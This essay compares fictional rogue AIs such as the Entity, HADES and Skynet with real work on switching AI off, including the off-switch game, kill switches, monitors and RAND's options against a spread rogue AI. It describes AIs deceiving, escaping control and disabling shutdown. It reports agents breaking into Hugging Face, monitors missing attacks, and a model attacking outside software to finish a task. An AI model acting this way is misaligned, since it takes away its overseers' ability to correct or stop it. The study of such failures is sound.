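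In *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), a game by the Dutch studio Guerrilla Games, people die after failing to stop the machines. The player controls Aloy, a young hunter who lives about a thousand years from now among small tribes and animal-shaped robots. She explores the ruins and recordings of the civilisation before hers and gradually learns what happened to it.

In the 2060s the businessman Ted Faro sells military robots that can build more of themselves and run on living matter when they have no other fuel. One swarm stops obeying orders. Faro has made the robots very hard to hack and left himself no back door, the same protection that makes Colossus impossible to stop. His former employee Elisabet Sobeck works out that the swarm will strip the Earth of life in little more than a year, but breaking its codes would take decades.

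The swarm has an off switch, but people will be dead long before it can be used, so Sobeck designs her plan around this. Zero Dawn is a hidden system run by an AI called GAIA. After the last people have died, it will keep working on the codes, broadcast the command that shuts down the swarm, make the planet habitable again and grow new human beings from stored genetic material. Soldiers and civilians die gaining time for the project because the authorities have told them, falsely, that it is a secret weapon that will save them if they hold out.

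The plan partly works. GAIA shuts down the swarm and brings back plants, animals and people. But Faro, who has survived in a bunker, deletes the archive meant to educate the new humans and kills the scientists who could have objected. He thinks people will be better off without the knowledge that led to the disaster. Aloy's contemporaries grow up knowing nothing about the swarm.

Zero Dawn is therefore a second try only in a limited sense. The species gets another chance, but everyone who made the first attempt is dead and Faro has destroyed most of the lessons. (In the sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West*, we learn that a few very rich people escaped into space, but they learned little of value there.) Sobeck's plan brings humanity back after its extinction, but doesn't save the people facing the swarm.

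Sobeck also has to trust an AI, GAIA, with everything at a time when nobody will be alive to correct it. Her team expected that GAIA might not get the new biosphere right the first time, so they gave it a part called HADES to wipe out a failed attempt and let GAIA begin again. Starting over harms nobody as long as no people are alive.

About twenty years before Aloy's adventure, a signal of unknown origin turns HADES into an independent AI. It then sets out to do its job, even though people now live in the world. GAIA arranges for a machine to produce a clone of Sobeck, named Aloy, and then destroys itself to stop HADES. HADES escapes and tries to wake the old swarm. Aloy fights her way to HADES and shuts it down with a device on her spear, so the game has a fairly conventional victory after all. After the credits, another character captures what remains of HADES, so the threat can return,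 as it does in the *Terminator* sequels.

### What the player experiences

In the plot, Aloy defeats HADES at the first attempt, though a player may need ten. Each time Aloy dies, the game goes back to an earlier save. She doesn't remember the failed attempt, because it isn't part of her story, but the player tries again knowing where the enemy will be and what didn't work. Players who are still stuck can lower the difficulty.

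A player who reloads a saved game in *Horizon Zero Dawn* is like the man in the diner in *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, who remembers his earlier attempts while everybody else starts afresh. The film's title resembles the "good luck, have fun" that players type to one another before an online match. The film makes reloading part of its plot, while the game leaves it out of the story, so the character seems to have everything at stake even though the player controlling her can't permanently lose.

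Players can't replay the extinction, however. They never control Sobeck, and no save goes back to the 2060s. They can listen to the recordings as often as they like, but they can't get Faro to build a back door. In the game, humanity's failure is fixed, and players can retry only the later battle, as many times as they need to win it. Some games delete a player's progress when the character dies, but even then players can start a new game and use what they learned from the last one.

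## Mission: Impossible and the virus that defeats the machine

In *Terminator 3*, John Connor goes looking for Skynet's core and finds that it doesn't have one. In a story with a virus ending, heroes can attack such a machine without finding it, because once they get hostile code into the network somewhere, the code can spread just as the machine did.

### Earlier viruses and what they cost

The best-known virus in film is used against aliens in *Independence Day* (1996), whose ships have impenetrable shields and are destroying the world's cities. David Levinson, a satellite technician, prepares the virus on his laptop, and he and a pilot fly a captured alien fighter into the mothership to upload it. The virus takes down the shields, so human pilots can destroy the ships. Levinson and his pilot leave a nuclear bomb behind and get home safely, though many others die in the air battle. Viewers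 have joked ever since about the laptop being compatible with alien computers.

Defeating the AI does more damage in later stories. In *Transcendence* (2014), the uploaded scientist Will Caster has spread through the world's networks, and the virus that destroys him also brings down the internet and most of the world's electricity. The film opens after this collapse, with a computer keyboard propping a door open. Will's wife Evelyn carries the virus in her own body and asks him to upload her. He works out what she is doing, but takes the virus in anyway after an attack on their base badly wounds her and his opponents threaten to kill a friend. He and Evelyn die together.

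The final season of the series *Person of Interest* (2016) sets one AI against another. Harold Finch built the Machine, which helps him save people, and its rival Samaritan has quietly taken over much of the government's surveillance. Finch steals a virus called Ice-9 that can infect almost any computer. Because it will destroy the Machine as well as Samaritan, he hesitates for a long time before releasing it. Computer systems fail around the world, but Samaritan has kept a copy out of the virus's reach and gets itself onto a satellite. Finch's friend John Reese dies on a rooftop while sending a copy of the Machine after it.

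In both AI stories, a virus that can reach everything the AI runs on will probably reach hospitals and power stations too. To spare them, people need a virus that harms only the AI, and to write one they have to know a great deal about how the AI works. The two most recent *Mission: Impossible* films are largely about a search for that knowledge.

### What the Entity can do

The rogue AI in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) is called the Entity. Its makers built it as a cyberweapon and tested it by trying to sabotage a new Russian submarine, the Sevastopol. It exceeded its orders, tricked the crew into sinking themselves with their own torpedo, and escaped onto the internet. Ethan Hunt (Tom Cruise), an agent of a secret American team called the Impossible Missions Force, sets out to destroy it.

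The Entity can get into the defence, intelligence and financial networks of every major power. It can pass for anyone who speaks through a device. In Venice it cuts into the team's radio, imitates Hunt's colleague Benji Dunn and directs Hunt into a fight. MovieQuotesandMore's *Dead Reckoning Part One Quotes* quotes officials warning that it can blackmail or bribe people after years of collecting their secrets. One official calls it an enemy that "is everywhere, and nowhere, and has no center".

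The AI's most useful ability is prediction. It tells Gabriel, the assassin who acts for it, that one of his own fighters will betray him, and she does. At an airport it makes Benji answer personal questions to disarm a bomb, and his colleague Luther Stickell realises that it is testing Benji to learn about him. The team can hide only by giving up digital equipment. A review in The Conversation describes them rediscovering paper archives and analogue communications.

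The film's characters are chasing a two-piece, cross-shaped key. It opens a chamber in the sunken submarine where the Entity's original source code is stored, and whoever has the code may be able to destroy or control the Entity. Denlinger, the American Director of National Intelligence, is the only official who knows this. When he offers the Entity an alliance, Gabriel kills him to protect the secret. At the end of the film, Hunt has the key, but the Entity is still active.

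### How the trap works

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) begins two months later. The Entity is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals and intends to wipe out humanity. Its human followers, some of them in the American armed forces, believe a better civilisation will come afterwards. By the climax, the Entity controls eight of the nine arsenals, according to GamesRadar+'s *The Final Reckoning ending explained*.

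The plan to stop it has four parts:

1. Hunt dives to the wreck and recovers the podkova, a module that holds the original source code.
2. Luther has written hostile code called the poison pill. It can defeat the Entity only if somebody connects it to the podkova.
3. The Entity has to survive its own war. The one safe place is the Doomsday Vault, an underground data store in South Africa, so it will move there before it launches the missiles.
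4. Luther has also built a storage drive, which the team plugs into the vault's server. When Hunt connects the pill to the podkova, the Entity goes into the drive instead of the vault's main computer, and Grace, a pickpocket who has joined the team, pulls the drive out.

Grace has 100 milliseconds to do it. Most people take about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, so she has to start moving before the Entity arrives. The film attributes her speed to her experience as a pickpocket. But 100 milliseconds would also have given the Entity time to leave again, since light in a fibre-optic cable can travel about 20,000 kilometres in that time, which is halfway round the Earth.

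The rest of the plan is hardly more reliable. Gabriel, whom the Entity has rejected, wants to control it himself. He steals the poison pill and leaves a nuclear bomb in Luther's workshop, and Luther dies while reducing the blast. Hunt has to climb from one biplane to another to get the pill back, and he connects it to the podkova while falling. Meanwhile, his colleagues have to contain a second bomb and open the vault, and the American president has to resist her advisers, who want her to launch missiles first.

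SlashFilm's *The Sum of Ethan Hunt's Choices* gives the film's own odds of success as "one in a trillion". At those odds, if all eight billion people on Earth each made one independent attempt, the chance of even one success would be under 1 per cent. The real odds can't be that bad, but the plan has many steps and fails if any one of them fails.

In the film they all work. Power fails briefly around the world, and no missiles launch. Grace later gives Hunt the drive containing the Entity. He has contained it, but the film doesn't show him destroying it.

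### A machine with no centre, in a box

The Entity has no single location, so the writers give it a reason to go to one. Skynet starts a nuclear war without any obvious way to protect the computers it runs on, but the Entity delays its launch until it can be sure of safety in the vault, according to Fandom's page on *The Final Reckoning*. The Entity is predictable because it needs to stay on, the same need that makes HAL dangerous, and its delay gives Hunt his chance.

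But moving to the vault would confine the Entity to one place only if no copies remained on other computers. Software usually moves by making a copy, and the original stays where it was until somebody deletes it. The film treats the Entity more like an object that can be in only one place at a time.

According to Fandom, a CIA analyst named William Donloe had been warning people about the Entity for years, and Denlinger covered up the records of the submarine's sinking. The Entity had killed a whole crew before most of the governments involved knew it existed.

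The Entity also foresees the attempt to stop it, at least in the first film. Luther thinks it has found a possible future in which Hunt wins. He suggests that it has arranged for Hunt either to die on a train or to kill Gabriel, the one person who could tell Hunt what the key is for. In the second film, its foresight seems to fail. It speaks to Hunt directly, shows him the coming war and demands access to the vault. This reveals where it will be to the one man it knows is trying to kill it, and it still goes to the vault.

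Whether people could manage without the machine is a harder question here than in *I, Robot*, because the president's advisers believe that destroying the Entity would also destroy cyberspace and the world that depends on it. In *Transcendence*, people suffer that loss. *The Final Reckoning* raises the possibility but avoids it, since Luther's drive removes the Entity and leaves everything else running. There would have been no second try, because the Entity had control of the missiles and needed only a safe place to wait.

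### Could the Entity already have won?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, objected to much of this after the first film. *Mission Impossible* (Mowshowitz, 2023) argues that the film makes it very clear why humanity would lose and then ignores it. The Entity has hacked every security service and can pretend to be anyone. Disconnecting important systems from the internet doesn't help, because the Entity can blackmail the people who work on them. It predicts the heroes' moves, and they discuss the possibility that anything they do is part of its plan. Yet it spends its time on elaborate games with Hunt, whose skill at picking pockets lets him win when he needs to.

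He also says the plan built on the key is obvious nonsense. The Entity improves itself, rewrites its own code and has taken over the internet, so he sees no reason why an early version of that code, left in a submarine, should be the one thing that can stop it. To him, the plot only makes sense if the key is useless and the Entity is using Hunt for some purpose of its own. He hoped that in the sequel somebody would try the old code, it would do nothing, everybody would die and the series would end.

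The sequel doesn't go that far, but it addresses some of Mowshowitz's complaints. The Entity turns out to want Hunt's help getting into the vault, and the old code now works only with the poison pill. Mowshowitz also complained that nobody in the first film suggests shutting down the internet. In the second, the president's advisers at least know what would be lost by destroying the Entity. None of this explains why a machine with so much control over people and networks needs Hunt's help.

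One reader of Mowshowitz's post gave an example of how the old code could still help stop the AI. Suppose a program's goal is to collect paperclips unless somebody emails it a picture of an octopus juggling, in which case it should stop. When it writes a better version of itself, it would try to keep the same goal, including the exception. The picture should still stop it after any number of rewrites, and somebody who read the original code could find that out. The Entity began as a weapon, and its makers might well have wanted a way to call it off.

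Another reader replied that what a program does can differ from what it values. It may stop when it sees the octopus without caring about keeping that feature, and could remove it as a defect. A third thought the idea was at least conceivable, but the designers would need to build a shutdown rule that the AI passes on to every successor and tries neither to trigger nor to prevent. It is unclear whether anyone could do that in real life. The exchange makes the key more plausible as a way to discover an off switch that already exists. It gives less support to the version in the sequel, where the code is an ingredient in a weapon and the Entity has had years to change.

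### Everybody wants to own it

Mowshowitz thinks *Dead Reckoning* gets one important thing nearly right. In the film, governments compete to control an AI that threatens them all, whereas people often imagine that humanity would unite against it under somebody like John Connor. The governments first see the Entity as an occasional help to their spies. When it becomes a danger to all of them, they race one another for the key. Kittridge, the head of the CIA, tells Denlinger that he wants to control the Entity, not kill it, and tells Hunt, "Whoever controls the Entity controls the truth." Luther observes that only Hunt wants to kill it.

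Each government has a reason to pursue the Entity whatever the others do. If the others agreed to destroy it, a government that kept it would dominate them. If the others are already trying to capture it, a government that gives up leaves it to them. But the Entity is worth capturing only if somebody can control it, and the films give little reason to think anyone can. Denlinger offers it a partnership and dies within minutes. Mowshowitz notices that even Hunt argues mainly that nobody should have so much power, rather than that trying to control the Entity would get everyone killed.

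The sequel continues this pattern until the last hour. Hunt asks the president's security cabinet to let him destroy the Entity. The cabinet opposes him, so the president has to authorise the mission in secret. At the vault, Kittridge arrives with armed men to take the source code while Gabriel is demanding it. In the gunfight, Benji is shot, the bomb starts counting down and Gabriel escapes with the poison pill. The people who want to own the Entity come closer to ruining the plan than the Entity does. Afterwards, Kittridge is annoyed to find the podkova ruined.

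The best defence of the two films is that their governments behave realistically, even though the technical plan is a fantasy. This behaviour damages the heroes' chances in a way that most stories about rogue AI leave out. People also disagree about VIKI and Skynet beforehand, but once the attack starts, every sensible person opposes them. The ending is a little awkward for Hunt's own principle, since he leaves with the Entity in his possession.

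### What a virus ending assumes

However the heroes deliver it, a virus can defeat the machine only if the machine has a flaw that neither it nor anyone else has repaired, the attackers have a route to the machine, and no uninfected working copy remains.

| Story | Why the virus works | How it gets in | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Independence Day* | The mothership controls the shields of the whole fleet | The aliens admit a captured fighter | Very little, since the bomb destroys the mothership |
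| *Transcendence* | Will's opponents have his source code | Will accepts it | Possibly some of his microscopic machines |
| *Person of Interest* | Ice-9 can infect almost any computer | Finch releases it from inside the National Security Agency | Copies of both AIs |
| *The Final Reckoning* | Hunt has the original source code | The Entity comes to the vault | The Entity, in a drive |

Software can carry an unrepaired flaw for years. Shellshock, a flaw in a program on millions of computers, went unnoticed for about 25 years until 2014. But people wrote and checked that program. The Entity can break into every intelligence service in the world, so it is extremely good at finding flaws in software and should be able to find its own. The virus therefore becomes less believable as the writers make the Entity a more dangerous hacker.

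The source code might also be less useful than it sounds. The program that runs one of today's AI models is fairly short, and most of the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that developers set by training it. People could learn little about that behaviour from the code alone. An early copy of the numbers would be more useful, because people could safely test attacks on it, but an attack that worked on the copy could still fail on a later version.

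Getting the virus in usually depends on the target's cooperation. The aliens let the fighter dock, Will takes the virus knowingly, and the Entity enters the drive by itself. Only Finch gets his virus in without the target's help, and his is also the one that leaves the enemy working.

Copies are the hardest problem. Suppose a virus disables each copy of an AI with 99 per cent probability, and the results are independent. With a hundred copies, the chance that none survives is 37 per cent. With a thousand, it is about one in 23,000. In practice the results wouldn't be independent. Identical copies share the same flaws, so a virus that works on one probably works on every other copy it can reach, which helps the attacker. But a copy on a computer with no connection to the rest, like Samaritan's, is safe whatever its flaws. A surviving copy could also study the attack and repair the flaw before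 coming back.

### What President Biden took from the film

In 2023, President Joe Biden watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David, where Reagan had watched *WarGames* forty years earlier. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched it with him, gave this account and said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*). The Associated Press published the report on 30 October, the day Biden signed an executive order that required leading developers to share safety test results with the government.

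Reed said only that Biden was already concerned and found further cause in the film. Mowshowitz went further, writing that it had made Biden far more worried about AI alignment, and one of his readers joked that it was the reason for the order. Fortune (2023) notes that it is unclear when Biden saw the film, which opened in July, and that the order had been months in the making. Reagan's question after *WarGames* started a review, but nobody has shown that *Dead Reckoning* changed anything in Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

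Biden had other reasons for concern. Reed said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software copy a voice from three seconds of speech. The Entity's imitation of Benji resembles these fakes. According to Boak and O'Brien, the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labelling what AI produces.

Reed's story suggests that a film can alarm a viewer even when he surely expects the hero to win. But it is an aide's impression of one man, and Biden had seen only the first half of the story. The Entity sinks a submarine in the opening minutes and is still free at the end, and Hunt doesn't beat it until the 2025 sequel.

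## What switching off a real AI system involves

Ethan Hunt's team stops the Entity by pulling a drive out of a server. Ever since the days when a computer filled a room, people have wondered whether they could stop a real thinking machine that simply.

### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

In May 1951 Turing gave a talk on BBC radio called *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He mainly argued that digital computers could reasonably be described as brains, but he also considered what would happen if machines came to think better than people. He said people might be able to keep the machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he didn't explain how they would recognise such a moment. Even if they succeeded, he said, humanity ought to feel greatly humbled.

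Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Science* in 1960 that because machines can act much faster than people, people may not understand what is going wrong until it is too late. In the second edition of his book *Cybernetics* (1961), he applied this to the off switch, arguing that people can't turn a machine off effectively unless they know that the danger point has come, and that having built the machine doesn't guarantee they will know.

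Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied to Wiener's article in the same journal a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them.

Samuel was right that a machine has no will of its own, but his allowance for subsidiary intentions concedes more than he seems to have noticed. The imaginary system that keeps a warehouse full has no wish to survive, but its goal still gives it a reason to stay on. His argument also fits programs that people write line by line better than models whose behaviour comes from training. Wiener's condition has held up better. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, stopping the agents was quick, but nobody noticed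 for three days that they needed to be stopped.

### When a machine would leave its switch alone

Turing's suggestion also assumes that the machine lets people turn off the power. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when it would. They imagined a robot that aims to do whatever is best for a particular person but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person (by disabling its off switch, for example), switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

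Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth, on average:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person knows whether the action is good or bad, she will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore does best by waiting, and it has a reason to keep the switch working, because the switch lets it use the person's better knowledge of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would turn out well or badly.

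This works only if the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. Suppose she presses the switch at random half the time. Her choice then gives the robot no information about the action. Waiting is worth −1, halfway between the values of acting and switching off, so the robot would do better to switch itself off.

The robot also has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. The following table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20, with switching off worth 0, and varies the probability that the action is good. The last column assumes that the person is equally likely to judge a good action and a bad one correctly.

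| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | How often the person must be right for waiting to be best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | More than 57% of the time |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | More than 82% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | More than 98% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never best, and equal to acting only if she is always right |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure would thus bypass a person who is right 95 times in 100. The robot in the last row is certain, like HAL, which insists that it cannot be wrong, so it has nothing to learn from her. It would regard every press of the switch as a mistake, so if it thinks she might press even once, it does better to disable the switch. This is harmless if the robot is right to be certain. If the action is really worth −20, the robot will carry it out anyway, and she will be unable to stop it.

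People shouldn't always make the final decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, the toddler can't judge how well it is doing it, and it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. To model an adult who sometimes gets things wrong, they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more depends on the decision, which is more favorable to people than the table is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both this assumption and their bell-shaped curve for the robot's beliefs unrealistic, and extends the result to any pattern of belief and human error. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

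The person also has to be informed as well as rational. If she knows only the odds in the first row, she will press the switch every time, since the action loses 2 on average. Suppose the robot has evidence that this is one of the good cases but can't show her. Waiting is worth 0, because she will switch it off, and acting is worth 10, so for her own good it will act without giving her the chance to stop it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases in which neither side sees everything. These cases matter more as machines become more capable, because a machine that knows much more than its operators will more often have evidence it can't show them.

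The game's largest assumption is that the robot is already trying to do what is best for the person and is unsure only about the details. A misaligned machine has a different goal, so it has no reason to treat a person's attempt to switch it off as useful advice. In earlier work from 2015, Nate Soares and others tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept being switched off without otherwise behaving differently. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of that work was a machine that had no preference between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

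Nobody programs today's models with a table of payoffs, so the game can't predict what they will do. In some experiments, though, models have resisted being shut down.

### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

In a striking recent case, people switched off two AI models and met no resistance from either. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department was using export controls. Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign person access to the models, inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody.

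Anthropic suspended access under protest. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern, which the company took to be a way of getting around Fable's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic said it had seen the method find only a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find, and it considered this a poor reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

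This was about as easy as switching off an advanced AI can be. The models ran on known servers, and customers used them over the internet without having copies. The worry was about what users might do with the models, and neither model was trying to stay on. Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers had an alternative. Only the company was likely to resist, and it obeyed the law. If the first attempt had failed, the government could have tried again the next morning.

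The order concerned foreign nationals, but the only quick way to comply was to cut off Americans as well.

None of this would work for a model whose developer had published its weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't recall it. Khawam argues that export controls can still do some good in such cases, but only at the right chokepoints. The developer would also be unable to recall the model if someone stole the weights or if the model copied itself to other people's machines.

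### No single button

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, September 2026) explains that there is no button for stopping dangerous AI, though it quotes President Trump saying that people will "always have something to stop them" and describing a little device that goes "Boom". A company can turn off an individual server, but its most capable systems run across many computers at once. Developers are therefore building several layers of defence to detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agent responsible and cut off what it needs to keep going.

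OpenAI rebuilt its procedures after some of its agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Another AI now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the activity. OpenAI says this arrangement would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It wants to fully automate shutdown in severe cases.

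This design's default is sensible because OpenAI's staff need proof to leave an agent running, whereas Bowman and Poole wanted proof before they would switch HAL off. But software can do a lot in half an hour, and the system works only if the first alarm goes off.

Monitoring often misses attacks designed to challenge it. In tests that Axios describes, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks of this kind. Half the attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and the monitor caught only eight every time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's defences and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since patched. Because these tests used deliberately difficult attacks, they don't show how often a monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour, but they suggest that Wiener's problem remains unsolved, even for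 companies watching their own models on their own computers.

Other kinds of switch take away something the agent needs. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials the agent uses to access other systems, and the company says this holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That would be effective against an agent that depends on those credentials, but much less so against one that has stolen others.

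In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only while they hold a valid licence and stop if it lapses. The missile silos in *WarGames* launch when headquarters is silent, whereas these chips would stop if their licence weren't renewed, which is much safer if it happens by mistake. The proposal would need chips that can withstand sophisticated tampering, and the countries with access to them would have to agree to put the mechanism in every advanced chip. It would not stop an AI running on older chips.

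Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list distributed systems, human dependence and detection among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. They treat control as a property of the whole arrangement around an AI, including the institutions that run it. On that view, a company might have a working switch and still lack control because nobody has the authority or the courage to use it.

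### RAND's three options for a system that has spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, considers a far harder case. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, that it can function without human maintainers, and that it is an imminent threat to humanity or to the US government. He looks for responses that could reach the whole planet and that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. This excludes cutting the power to particular data centres, which he thinks would usually be better when people know where to strike. It also excludes persuading the AI, so the paper doesn't assess fictional endings in which the hero talks the machine down.

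A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. At its full strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, which could be enough to ruin small components. But the pulse is that strong only over a limited area. Vermeer estimates that 50 to 100 explosions would be needed to cover the mainland United States at more than three-quarters of full strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time to let the atmosphere recover.

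A windowless building with metal walls cuts the electromagnetic pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be well shielded too. The electricity grid is more exposed, so the attack might cut off the AI's power even if its computers survived. But people would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to keep fighting, so an AI with backups or shielded robots could end up with the advantage. The attack would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with nuclear strikes of their own. Nobody can find out beforehand how well the plan would work, because the only realistic test is to carry it out.

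**Shutting down the internet.** This would stop the AI spreading and prevent its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The companies that run the internet's backbone could withdraw the routes they announce to one another, which would make most of the network unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and there is no published list of them.
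- The operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. There are only 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States. Other computers keep their own records, however, so most lookups would go on working for about a day. An AI could avoid the problem altogether by using the numbers, since names exist for the convenience of people.
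- People could physically disconnect the exchange points where networks meet, and the undersea cables. There are more than a thousand exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Hitting the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would still carry some.

Any of these could interrupt banking, traffic control, public safety and military systems, and none would remove the AI from any computer. People would still have to remove it, and organise that work without the internet.

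**Sending in other AI.** One kind of AI, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself across the world's computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue and delete it. The vermin would ideally contain a kill switch so that people could clear them out afterwards, but the rogue might find the switch and use it first. The hunter poses a worse problem, because it may need to be as independent as the rogue to beat it, and any limits that keep it under human control could make it lose. Its one real advantage is that people could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue would have to steal computing power.

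This resembles the fictional ending in which a virus defeats the AI, except that it might not work. Vermeer considers it the most likely of the three options to succeed, though highly speculative. He also suggests combining them by releasing the hunters first, then shutting down the internet, and using the nuclear pulse as a last resort. That order makes sense because the hunters need a network to travel on.

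He concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that the lack of a cure makes prevention even more important. The films almost entirely skip the planning. Their heroes improvise, which is the only option left on a first critical try if nobody has a plan before the AI is loose.

The pessimism depends partly on the assumptions. An AI that still needs people to run power stations and replace broken parts would be far more vulnerable than Vermeer's, and most of the incidents people could plausibly face lie between his scenario and the withdrawal in June. Another RAND paper is more hopeful even about very capable systems. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the paper predicts that people will be able to design practical safeguards for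 American infrastructure against a future superintelligence. If they worked, these safeguards would also protect against human attackers using such a system, which would make published weights much less dangerous. The post itself argues that this will be difficult but should be attempted.

### Would ordinary safeguards stop the film villains?

In an undated article for IBM, which sells tools for governing AI, Gomstyn and Jonker argue that fairly routine engineering would have ended most rogue-AI films early. They suggest electronic boundaries that a robot can't cross, remote kill switches like the one that can stop a Tesla, limits on what code an AI may run, and other AIs to check its decisions. Ben Gelman, a data scientist at the security company Sophos, tells them that modern geofencing makes many robot films "almost trivial", because the limit is in the hardware and the robot can't reprogram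 it.

This is persuasive for stories about one robot in one house, such as *Ex Machina* or *M3GAN*. The robots' owners take few precautions.

The argument is less convincing for the machines that threaten everybody. Gelman says Skynet could have had no outgoing connections, so that people could shut down its hardware. But the air force bought Skynet to control weapons, which it couldn't do without a connection to them. The builders of Colossus could have included an off switch but chose not to. A remote kill switch also needs a remote link. In *I, Robot*, VIKI takes over the robots through the company's link to them, so VIKI would probably have controlled the kill switch as well.

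Checking one AI with another is a good idea, and it appears in *2001*. HAL's twin on Earth catches the mistake, but the crew put off acting on the warning. Gomstyn and Jonker also recommend having many developers, since one company's robots could defend people against another's. That would help only if the different companies' robots failed independently, and the experiments that followed the July 2026 test give some reason to doubt that they would.

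The same test shows how ordinary safeguards tend to fail in practice. Keeping an AI off the internet is simple and would have prevented the incident, but the testers chose not to do it. In Anthropic's own four incidents, people meant to keep the AI offline but made mistakes. Gomstyn and Jonker are right that the tools exist, but they describe a world where nobody is in a hurry, wants the machine to do more, or makes a mistake.

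### What developers and laws require

Developers have begun to write shutdown into the rules for their models. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing tasks. Under the draft, Microsoft's models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only way to finish it is to get around the rules. The second rule would have forbidden what Claude Mythos 5 did in July, when it attacked a stranger's software to complete a security exercise. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide how it develops models from 2027.

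The robot in the off-switch game accepts shutdown because it is unsure, and stops accepting it once it is sure enough. Microsoft instead wants a rule that makes a model accept shutdown however sure it is. That would be safer if training can instil the rule and the rule holds in situations the trainers didn't foresee, but Yudkowsky doubts both.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, puts the duty on the people around the machine. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system the law classes as high-risk must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters. In *WarGames*, the general is told that unplugging the computer would cause the missiles to launch. Stopping a machine that controls missiles, or a ship's air supply, may be the most dangerous thing anyone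 can do to it, unless the designers have prepared for that.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the Act requires a way to deactivate systems safely but does not address the possibility that a system might escape human control. They consider it debatable how well such measures would work in practice. A shutdown button would not stop a copy of the system running on somebody else's computer.

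American law covers shutdowns less fully. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it. The June withdrawal relied on export controls, which Congress did not design for that purpose. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, notes that the administration has not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders don't know which ones it covers. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a clear and fair procedure based on technical facts.

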